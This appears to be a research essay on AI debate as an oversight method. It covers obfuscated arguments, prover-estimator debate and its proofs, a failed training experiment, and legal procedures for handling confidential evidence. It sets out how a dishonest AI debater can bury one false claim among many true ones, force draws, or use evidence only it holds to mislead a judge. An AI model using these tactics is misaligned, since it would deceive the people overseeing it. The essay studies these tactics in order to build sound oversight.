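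Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must be substantial enough that assuming it when it is false makes the wrong answer easier to support. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends each point in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

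As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. They published examples about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the errors without checking every claim.

The trials are weak evidence of how often the tactic works. In a 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for them. The team had written a number of these arguments and looked them over, and Barnes did not think other people should necessarily be convinced. The team had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the errors. The questions confuse intelligent people, so an experienced physicist might have spotted mistakes that these debaters missed.

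Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from the evidence in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work and is therefore a likely result of debate in some settings. The two-pipe debate fits the claim that it emerged naturally, since Barnes ran into the problem without looking for it. But a few arguments written by people are weak evidence of what AI debaters would learn in training.

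### Splitting a number that nobody can factor

The case that such arguments can exist doesn't depend on the physics trials. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that somebody made by multiplying two secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors. Bob, who is honest, says that it does. He runs a primality test, a quick procedure that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test works. Alice says that it has none, and offers two subclaims:

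1. There is no prime factor smaller than X.
2. There is no prime factor larger than X.

She chooses X so that each subclaim seems about equally likely to be true. Bob knows that at least one of them is false but not which. If he could always tell which, he could find a factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range, but factoring numbers like this is so hard that much encryption relies on the difficulty.

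Alice can also use more than two subclaims. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), she divides the range of possible factors into many intervals and claims that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and Bob can find them only by checking the intervals one by one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look quite different, and Bob could probably explain to the judge that finding a mistake in his proof would be far easier than factoring RSA-2048. If Alice can't find a mistake, there probably isn't one, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor means very little because he wouldn't have found it anyway. Barnes and Christiano worry more about subjects in which the judge can't make this comparison. They note that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

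### One false claim among 1,024

The error is easier to follow in their second example, which comes from formal logic. Suppose Alice is defending a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true. She then makes two subclaims, that A is true and that A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

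The two subclaims together prove F, which is false, so they can't both be true. If A is true, only the second is false, and if A is false, only the first is. Alice has therefore turned one false claim into two claims, exactly one of which is false, and even she doesn't know which.

She defends each of them with the help of another undecided statement:

| Subclaim | Alice supports it with |
|---|---|
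| A | B ⇒ A, and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A ⇒ F | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F), and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

There are now four claims, and again exactly one is false:

| If | the false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each row has a 25% chance. Alice can continue for as long as she likes, because every true claim splits into two true ones and the false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

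If the judge checks ten of those claims at random, the chance of finding the error is 10 in 1,024, or about 1%. In a debate that follows one line of dispute, Bob finds it only about 0.1% of the time, because he has to choose the right half ten times in a row and, as Shah and colleagues point out, can do no better than guess. The earlier result about circuits avoided this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power.

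Two of the 2020 rules that normally favour honesty do much less to favour it when an argument is obfuscated. The first, which Elasky suggested borrowing, makes a debater pay for another round. A debater who knows where the error is recovers the payments by winning, while one who attacks a sound argument does not. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can't find the error, so they also lose their payments in nearly every debate.

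The second rule covers probabilities. Bob doesn't know which of the 1,024 claims is false, so he can honestly say only that each has a 99.9% chance of being true, while Alice says 100%. If the judge favoured whoever was closer to the truth, Alice would win 99.9% of the time. Barnes and Christiano's scoring rule instead heavily penalises a debater for being confident and wrong, as Alice would be in a debate that reached the false claim. But reaching it would take about a thousand debates on average, and the judge would have to recognise that the claim was false.

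### What a failed search for a flaw is worth

If an argument stands unless someone shows a flaw in it, Alice nearly always wins. How much a judge should trust her argument depends on how good Bob is at finding flaws. Suppose he finds an existing flaw with probability f and can't show one that doesn't exist. By the odds rule for silence, his failure to show a flaw then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 1/(1 − f).

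| Chance that Bob would find a flaw (f) | Odds multiplied by | A 50% belief that the argument is sound becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 50.2% |

When Bob had the whole story and could expose a flaw by quoting a decisive line, f was probably high, so his silence was good evidence that there was no flaw. In the logic example, ten random checks give an f of about 0.01, so the judge learns almost nothing if they turn up no flaw. Someone would have to check 922 of the 1,024 claims to reach an f of 0.9.

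The judge often doesn't know f either. A judge who thought f was equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.01 would raise their confidence in the argument from 50% to about 65% after Bob failed to find a flaw. That is much too low if Bob was able to find flaws in this sort of argument, and too high if he wasn't.

Barnes and Christiano include this uncertainty in their account of the problem. An obfuscated argument is hard to tell from a sound one only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have shown any flaw that existed. That claim may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. The honest debater may also know it is true from having seen many similar problems, but be unable to explain this to a layperson.

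A judge who draws an adverse inference against Bob concludes that there is no flaw, because Bob would have shown it if there were. That would be sensible if Bob controlled the evidence, as the jeweller in *Armory* controlled the stone, but he doesn't know where the flaw is. The judge is like a court that orders a company to hand over a test report, learns that nobody wrote one, and tells the jury to assume that the report was damaging. The threat of losing can't make Bob produce something he doesn't have, so in training it would mostly discourage him from challenging long arguments or encourage him to make up a flaw.

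Discovery and cross-examination don't solve this problem, because Alice doesn't know where the error is either. Inspecting her activations might usefully show that she doesn't believe her own conclusion, but it couldn't show which of the 1,024 claims is false.

### The same complaint about a sound argument

A judge can't take Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. In the factoring debate, Alice can claim to know that Bob's proof contains a mistake but say she can't find it. In either case, the judge sees a long argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says is probably flawed. Checking a single step rarely shows which case it is, because every step of the sound argument is correct and so are almost all steps of the obfuscated one.

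| Judge's rule | Sound argument, dishonest critic | Obfuscated argument, honest critic |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the critic shows a flaw | right | wrong about 99% of the time |
| Reject if the critic says there is a flaw | wrong | right |

The 99% figure assumes ten random checks of the 1,024 claims. If half of all arguments were sound and half obfuscated, the first rule would be right 50.5% of the time and the second 50%. Training would probably make this worse, because the first rule rewards debaters for writing longer and more fragile arguments, and the second rewards critics for objecting to every argument.

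Calling the debate a draw does little to solve the problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. In the interview with Filan, Barnes was as worried about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because debate would be unusable if it kept ending in draws.

The judge also can't reject arguments just for being long and easy to break, because honest arguments can be too. Barnes and Christiano published parts of two honest arguments from the physics debates. One had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The largest gap between the two debaters' probabilities on its final claims was about 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably too much to ask.

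Another possible warning sign of obfuscation is that the argument isn't the debater's real reason for its belief, but this is often true of honest arguments too. An expert may reach an answer through intuitions and shortcuts, then have to construct a quite different argument for a judge who doesn't share them.

### Arguing about the kind of argument

One reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of the suspect kind. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. A physicist who has worked through many problems might say only that one way of setting them up feels clean and another messy. In the 2021 interview, Barnes gave an example from the judge's side. Barnes might find an argument about mechanics fishy because an argument from energy would usually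 be simpler, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looks like.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces this feeling with a calculation. After Alice divides her claim into subclaims, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues there. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

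Suppose Alice says a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it support it. If she claims that 66 do, but a majority do not, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them. Checking ten of the 66 at random would expose at least one error 96% of the time. If she claims that only 50 do, a single error is enough to change the answer, and ten random checks might catch it only 20% of the time. In that case, Bob can object to her argument without having found anything wrong with it.

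Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the first of these examples. If a conclusion needs all its subclaims to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so a single error is easiest to hide in arguments of this type. If ρ is the same at each of d levels, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only to answer the final questions. In the logic example, each claim rests on two subclaims that must both be true, so ρ is 2, and with ten levels ρᵈ is 1,024. By their formula, a judge who wanted to be right at least 90% of the time would need about 820 checks, even with an honest Bob helping.

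Under this rule, honest debaters also lose when their arguments are fragile. Alice may have a correct argument that fails if any of its thirty steps is wrong, and no less fragile way to make her case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limitation because their protocol can't tell true arguments of this kind from false ones. They also think people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough human judgments. That seems right for the statistical example, but it is harder to accept for the physics debates, where the honest arguments were fragile too.

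Bob could also test whether Alice can do what she claims. In the factoring debate, she says that every interval contains no factor, as if she could tell. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that Bob multiply two primes of his own and give the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy says the number has no factors, Bob reveals the two primes and wins. If it admits it can't tell, Bob has some reason to say that Alice couldn't tell about RSA-2048 either.

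For this to work, Bob must be able to make problems that he knows the answers to and that Alice can't tell from the real ones. That is easy with prime numbers but not in general. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, it is too hard to produce a suitable puzzle along with its answer. A reader also objected that the copy could answer "I don't know" to every test. Bob would then need to show that his problems were about as difficult as those in the debate, and the researchers did not know how to formalise that. It also isn't clear what a planted problem would be in a debate about icebergs.

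### Writing out the whole argument

The other reply is to make both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge can follow. Alice can't leave parts of her case to be filled in later, and any step can be checked. Barnes and Christiano agree that this works, but they point out that if there is enough computing power to check every step, there is little need for a debate. A model trained to imitate a human judge could instead read both arguments and look for errors.

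If the debaters have to write out the full argument, debate can cover only arguments they have time to write. In the ten-level example, a debate along a single line puts 20 claims before the judge, while the full argument has 2,046 claims below the original one. With twenty levels, the counts are 40 and more than two million. In complexity theory terms, the class of problems debate can handle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, roughly those with a written proof short enough to check quickly with the help of some randomness.

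Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from programming. A coding agent that has made a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In an ordinary debate, it would have to explain only the function that the critic attacked. (Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 protocol, relies on a full written argument of this sort.)

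Some knowledge is even harder to write down. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could, in a reasonable time, write out a step-by-step argument that would make a layperson equally confident. An AI model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. Barnes explained to Filan that the model could, in principle, defend the rule by claiming that it did well on each half of the training data, and let the opponent challenge either claim. But the opponent would be guessing which half to challenge, because neither debater remembers how the rule did on each example.

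## Prover-estimator debate, which makes the claimant show more

When a debater writes out a full argument, a careful opponent can find any error in it, but somebody has to read it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, spare the judge most of that reading. As in the circuit version of debate, Alice writes out every step and the judge checks only the one that Bob disputes. They call the protocol "doubly efficient" because the judge does very little work and the honest debater does only a moderate (polynomial) amount, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

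In the proofs by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an oracle answers questions about individual steps. An oracle is an outside source that a computation can query but not look inside. Here it is mainly human judgment, though it can also be a web search or a camera. Older theorems show how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful computer, but they don't hold when that work depends on an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this by making two debaters compete.

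People don't all judge alike, so one version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because its method is flawed. She also has to predict how many people would agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if about 75% of them see the flaw. The number of answers the judge needs grows with K², where K measures how far small errors in individual judgments can move the final result. (The constants in the proof are impractical. Even with K = 1, they call for about 20 million answers on the disputed step.)

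Li and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate could cut the judge's work on a branching argument to a single question, but the debaters would still have to work through every branch. With three levels and 99 subclaims for each claim, the bottom level alone has 970,299 claims. The method also excludes conclusions that nobody can write out a full case for, such as those based on a model's rule of thumb.

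### Probabilities in place of a found flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, goes back to following one line of dispute. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show that he is wrong. Bob no longer has to find the faulty subclaim.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
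2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. These new figures imply a probability for the claim that Alice split. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
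5. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim, up to a fixed number of rounds.
6. At the end, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise each round. Alice also gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average when Bob assigns her answer a higher probability.

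Suppose a software patch has three parts and works only if all three are correct. Alice says it works, and Bob disputes this. Both debaters have good reason to think that exactly one part is faulty, but neither can tell which. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess which part is faulty, and he would be right a third of the time.

Here Bob gives the patch a 0% chance of working and each part a 67% chance of being correct. Alice picks a part and says that 67% is too low. Two-thirds of the time, the judge finds that the part is correct and she gains 0.33. The rest of the time, it is faulty and she loses 0.67. Her average gain is zero, and it would be no better if she said "too high". She also gets no opening reward, because Bob gave her answer no chance, so her obfuscated argument earns her nothing even though he never found the bug.

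A dishonest Bob might try the same thing against a sound argument. Suppose instead that Alice supports the patch with three separate checks, all of them good, and everyone agrees that two good checks are enough. Each round's stakes are 1.5 times the previous round's, so the opening reward is worth at most 0.44, the consistency check at most 0.67 and the judge's verdict at most 1.

| What Bob does | His figure for the patch | His figure for each check | Opening reward | Consistency | Judge's verdict | Alice's total |
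|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 100% | 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Doubts throughout | 20% | 47% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Doubts, then gives in | 20% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.62 |

In the second row, Bob says there is a 20% chance that all three checks are good and an 80% chance that only one is, with each equally likely to be the good one. His estimates are consistent, but they give each check only a 47% chance of being good, and the judge will find that any check Alice picks is good. Bob loses 0.18 either way because of his false doubts. So a critic who complains that there must be a flaw somewhere does badly against this argument but well against the obfuscated one.

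### What Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved

Let V be Alice's total reward, E[V] its average, d the number of rounds and ρ the factor by which the stakes rise each round. The completeness result protects an honest Alice. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable (a condition explained below), she can guarantee herself

E[V] ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob, however powerful. In the example, ρ is 1.5 and d is 1, which gives the 0.44 in the first row.

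The soundness result limits a dishonest Alice. Whatever strategy she uses, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who can hold her to

E[V] ≤ P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. This average runs over all the questions that Alice might face. With the same ρ and d, an Alice who is right on 70% of questions gets at most 0.31 plus η, so training has a reason to make her more honest. The soundness result doesn't require her argument to be stable.

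Together, the results imply a limit on how often Alice should be wrong after training if Bob adapts fully to each change in her strategy, an arrangement known as a Stackelberg equilibrium. If Alice cannot answer the subclaims on at most 1% of questions, her arguments are unstable on at most 1%, and training gets close enough to the equilibrium, she ends up wrong on fewer than 5% of questions.

These guarantees hold on average, so a judge can't rely on them to settle a particular question. Li and colleagues designed their October 2026 protocol partly to fix this. It handles the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds for each question. Bob can also follow the same instructions whatever Alice does, whereas in prover-estimator debate his winning strategy depends on hers, which makes training harder.

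### How Bob keeps up

Bob's probabilities can be wrong, as long as Alice can't tell, on average, where they are wrong. Suppose he gives every part of a patch the same probability, and Alice notices that this is too low for short functions. She could profit by picking short functions and saying "too low". But if Alice can detect that error, so can Bob, and he can raise his probabilities for short functions before she sees them.

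Brown-Cohen and colleagues build Bob's entire strategy from corrections like this one. He starts by treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely, then corrects for any test that Alice could use against him. They prove that after a limited number of corrections, she has no useful test left. Each correction uses computations that Alice could do herself, so Bob's effort is a multiple of hers, however hard the subclaims are to settle, and in the factoring example he never has to factor the number.

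For q subclaims in a round, the bound on the size of Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), so each extra subclaim multiplies the bound by about eight. With three subclaims the factor is 512, and with ten it is about a billion. Bob's effort is therefore comparable to Alice's only if she splits each claim into only a few subclaims.

The proof also doesn't give a practical way to build Bob, because each correction requires the right answers, which nobody has for hard questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists but rely on training to find one.

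### What stability demands

In a stable argument, small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error about the conclusion. Specifically, an argument is ρ-stable if Bob's implied probability for the main claim is within ρε of the truth whenever his probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth. Li and colleagues use the same ρ to measure an argument's sensitivity.

The 2025 paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. The original definition limited Bob's errors in conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given what he has said about earlier ones. The corrected definition limits his errors in marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now among the paper's six authors.

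The difference is large even with three checks. Suppose all three are good, the claim needs only two, and Bob may be off by 10 percentage points. If this limit applies to his conditional probabilities, he can give the claim at most a 2.8% chance of being false, because he can't make one bad check a strong sign of another. If it applies only to the marginal probabilities, he can say that bad checks always come in pairs. He can then give each of the three possible pairs a 5% chance, which makes each check 10% likely to be bad and the claim 15% likely to be false. Alice can challenge him on only one check at a time, and his error on each is still 10 points.

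The original definition required errors to shrink as they moved up toward the main claim. The corrected one lets them grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but an honest Alice's guaranteed reward, 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels, falls quickly as ρ rises. Designers need to run roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal. With three levels of 99 subclaims and a ρ of 4, that is about 64 debates, while the full argument has 970,299 claims at its bottom level.

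### Uncertainty now counts against Alice

In prover-estimator debate, an argument fails unless Alice can show that Bob's doubts are misplaced, whereas in the earlier debates it stood unless Bob showed a flaw. This resembles a burden of production, because Alice must supply subclaims that will hold up when the judge checks them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who can't find a bug but can see where bugs are likely and ask for more tests there. Alice then needs enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if no single test convinces Bob.

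Bob has to express his doubt as a probability and is penalized if it is wrong, whereas a party in court can point out that the record contains no evidence without giving odds on what the missing evidence would show.

This becomes a problem for Alice when her claim is true but her only arguments for it are fragile. Suppose the patch has 30 parts, all of them necessary and correct. Bob says exactly one part is faulty and gives each a 97% chance of being correct. Alice knows he is wrong, but she gains only about 0.03 whichever part she picks. That is far below the 0.44 that a stable argument guarantees in a protocol set up for a ρ of 1.5. Setting ρ to 30 would restore her guarantee but reduce it to 1/900, so her reward in training would hardly depend on whether she was honest.

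Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some true claims and argue that it "errs on the side of safety". Alice needs only one stable argument, so training should push her to look for one. They also suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer can check, since a mathematical proof usually fails if any step is wrong.

The defence is convincing if rejecting a claim leaves things as they were, such as when a hospital keeps checking prescriptions the old way. It is less convincing if the true claim is a warning. If the hospital already uses the AI system and Alice has only a fragile argument that it is dangerous, rejecting her argument could hurt patients.

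Barnes raised a more basic objection in a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the original version. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the original examples, where the problem was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, not just reject both. Irving agreed that the paper shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. But Barnes also thought the honest debaters in the physics trials might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

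How often such arguments exist is an open question. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, suggested testing this with debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like in that case.

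Brown-Cohen and Irving wanted to make arguments stable by collecting many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote, but they recognised that a judge may not be able to tell whether the pieces are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note that specialists have not checked, calculates what happens when the pieces are not independent. If each of 11 studies independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If all 11 rely on the same dataset, which has a 10% chance of being faulty, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time. Adding more studies based on that dataset doesn't help, and a judge who checks how often each study is wrong will see 10% in both cases.

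### Evidence that only Alice has

The theorem deals with flaws that neither debater has the computing power to find. A reader asked Irving what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the proof gives both debaters the same abilities, and that any such result needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". If the debaters are similar models and Bob can see either Alice's context or her thoughts, Irving thinks she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. If she is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

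The opening reward can favor lying when Alice has evidence that Bob lacks. Suppose Alice has read a report showing that the hospital's system often misses errors in children's prescriptions. Bob hasn't seen it and gives the system a 90% chance of being safe. With the stakes from the patch example, Alice's average opening reward is 0.40 if she answers "safe" and 0.04 if she answers "unsafe". The rewards in later rounds don't depend on which answer she gave, so she does better to lie. In the proof, Bob could use Alice's abilities to correct his 90%. In practice, he can do that only if he can consult a copy of Alice that has the report.

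The last round also requires a judge who can find out whether the remaining claim is true. If the debaters argue about a coin that nobody can uncover, or about a test that nobody has run, Bob's probabilities are never checked against the right answer, and the theorem doesn't apply.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) questions debate's assumption that two equally capable models are available and one of them is truthful. It offers protocols in which a weak verifier questions a single model without an opponent. One of them works when the final answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers were wrong. That condition is close to stability, so removing Bob doesn't help with a claim that has only fragile arguments.

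### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with a version of the protocol. Each debate used a long reading passage from QuALITY and began with a claim that a certain answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model with about a billion parameters. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. They checked each final subclaim several times and took a majority vote.

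Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each question in a batch. Guan and Hou updated the estimator at every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Every fifth iteration, they also updated the prover through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct answers. This schedule follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' recommendation that the estimator adapt to the prover before the prover changes again.

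Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score varied widely between iterations. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. Guan and Hou concluded that an untrained prover would probably have behaved much the same.

Larger versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better. Their provers' rewards hovered near zero, and the estimators' scores still fluctuated. Training the largest version for only 120 iterations took four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had the whole passage.

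Guan and Hou explain the failure as a mismatch between incentives and learning. A game may reward honesty at its equilibrium without giving the models a way to reach that equilibrium through training. In their account, the problems reinforced one another. Incoherent subclaims made the judge's verdicts noisy, noisy verdicts kept the estimator from learning good probabilities, and a poor estimator gave the prover little useful feedback.

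They describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, but the experiment can't support that claim. They list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among its limitations. The prover also barely changed during training, so the experiment can't show whether successful training would make it honest. The result is better evidence that the protocol is hard to train, at least with weak models, than that its incentives are wrong.

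The experiment also didn't test obfuscation or hidden evidence, because Guan and Hou built no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, and the estimator could read the passage, so the prover had no private source. They recommend getting reliable verdicts on simple subclaims first, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are good. They would try deep arguments with hidden flaws only after joint training works.

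## Evidence that must stay confidential

The theorem behind prover-estimator debate assumes that Bob can know whatever Alice knows, but some evidence should be kept from him. Medical records may show that an employee is fit to work at heights, but Alice may have a duty to keep them private. A molecule's structure may show that a new drug is worth buying, but a competitor who saw it could copy the molecule. If the judge marks Alice down for withholding such evidence, the judge penalizes her for keeping a legitimate secret, but taking her word for it rewards any debater that makes up confidential evidence.

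### Describing what a party withholds

In US civil courts, a party that withholds material as privileged must first describe it well enough for the other parties to assess that claim, but without revealing the privileged content (Rule 26(b)(5)(A), as explained in Reed Smith's *It Has Been a Privilege*). Parties usually do this with a privilege log, which typically gives each document's date, author, recipients and general subject, and the reason for withholding it. The rules don't require a log, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025).

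In the hospital debate, Alice's entry for the unfavorable report might read "test on 200 prescriptions for children, 14 March, 12 pages, contains patient records". Bob would learn that the test took place and what it covered, but not how well the system performed. He could then argue that the privacy rule protects the patients' names but not the table of results. The judge would also learn that Alice has a report, which judges in the economic models could not establish.

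The party with the secret writes the log, so if Alice leaves the report off, Bob is no better informed than before. Logs have also long caused disputes and expense, as Bell and Garcia Daneshvar note in *Revamping Privilege Logging* (2024). Since December 2025, parties have had to discuss at the start of discovery how and when they will describe what they withhold. Instead of a log written by Alice, designers of a debate can use the record of files that she could open.

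### Private inspection and substitutes

A judge who doubts that a document must stay confidential can read it in private. This is a good way to find out whether it deserves protection, but the practice is riskier when the document also bears on the verdict, because the judge then sees evidence that one side has had no chance to answer.

In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights contrasted two of its earlier decisions on judges privately inspecting secret evidence. It had accepted the practice in a case where the trial judge kept the defence informed and let it argue about disclosure as far as secrecy allowed. In *Edwards and Lewis* (2004), it had found a trial unfair because the judge who saw the secret material also had to decide a question of fact to which it might have been relevant. In an AI debate, one model could inspect the confidential evidence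 and report only whether the privacy claim is valid, while a different model decides who wins.

Courts can also replace a secret document with something less revealing. Section 4 of the US Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge in a criminal case approve a redacted copy, a summary, or a formal admission of the facts that the document would prove. Prosecutors can ask for this at a private hearing without the defence. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) write in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that the Act eases the choice between revealing a secret and dropping the charges. The Act doesn't cover civil cases or unclassified sensitive material, and prosecutors have sometimes dropped a case to keep an investigative method secret.

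A substitute works well when the useful part of a document is separate from the secret part. Alice could admit that the system caught only 120 of the 200 errors in children's prescriptions, and no patient would lose any privacy. But if Bob suspects that the testers chose unusually easy prescriptions, he needs to see the prescriptions themselves.

Trade secrets such as a molecule's structure usually go to the other side under a protective order, which limits who may see them and what they may do with them. Bamberger and colleagues point out that these orders can fail through carelessness or malice. The orders can also stop lawyers from discussing important evidence with their own clients.

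### Closed hearings and special advocates

*A. and Others* was about a more drastic procedure. After the attacks of September 2001, the UK detained foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport, because no country would take them without a real risk of ill-treatment. Detainees could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a court that heard the evidence as follows:

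1. The government divided its evidence into "open" material, which the detainee saw, and "closed" material, which neither the detainee nor the detainee's lawyers saw.
2. A separate lawyer, the special advocate, read the closed material and acted for the detainee.
3. In closed hearings, the special advocate could argue for more disclosure, question the government's witnesses and challenge the evidence.
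4. After first seeing the closed material, the special advocate could not contact the detainee or the detainee's lawyers without SIAC's permission.
5. SIAC issued one judgment that the detainee could read and another that the detainee could not.

The main objection is that people cannot answer evidence they cannot see. A special advocate may read that a detainee met a bomb-maker in a café in May, but cannot ask the detainee where he was that month. The detainee may have hospital records that disprove the meeting and never learn that they matter.

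The European Court of Human Rights did not ban the procedure, but it set a minimum for disclosure. Detainees must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. If the government says that someone attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, that person can offer an alibi without knowing who informed on them. If the open material contains only general assertions, and the decision rests solely or to a decisive degree on closed material, the procedure is unfair. The court applied this test to nine of the eleven applicants (the other two had left the UK within three months):

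| Applicants | What the open material told them | Was the procedure fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Detailed allegations, such as meetings with named suspects at specific places and dates | Yes |
| Two | Evidence that they had moved or raised money, but not the evidence linking it to terrorism | No |
| Two | Mainly that they belonged to named extremist groups | No |

The second row is the most useful for debate. Those two applicants saw a good deal of genuine evidence, but none of it covered the step that made the money incriminating. So the amount of disclosure matters less than whether it covers the disputed point. According to UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others*, all nine judges in a later House of Lords case followed the ruling and applied it to control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects without a criminal trial.

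A similar minimum would probably help an AI debater less than it helped the detainees, who knew where they had been and whom they had met. Bob has no private knowledge of the hospital's patients, so he can use a summary only if it points to something he can check. If Alice says that a confidential test covered children's prescriptions on two wards, Bob can make up similar prescriptions and run the system on them, but he can't do this if she says only that confidential evidence shows the system is safe.

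AI debate, however, can avoid much of the damage the contact ban does. Designers could give the confidential file to a saved copy of Bob, let it argue before a separate inspecting model, and then delete it. The copy would have all the information Bob had when they saved it, so it would not need to contact him. The inspecting model should publish no more than a short verdict, since a longer account could leak parts of the file. Checking the account for accuracy would not prevent this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can still choose which true facts to convey.

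### Proof without disclosure

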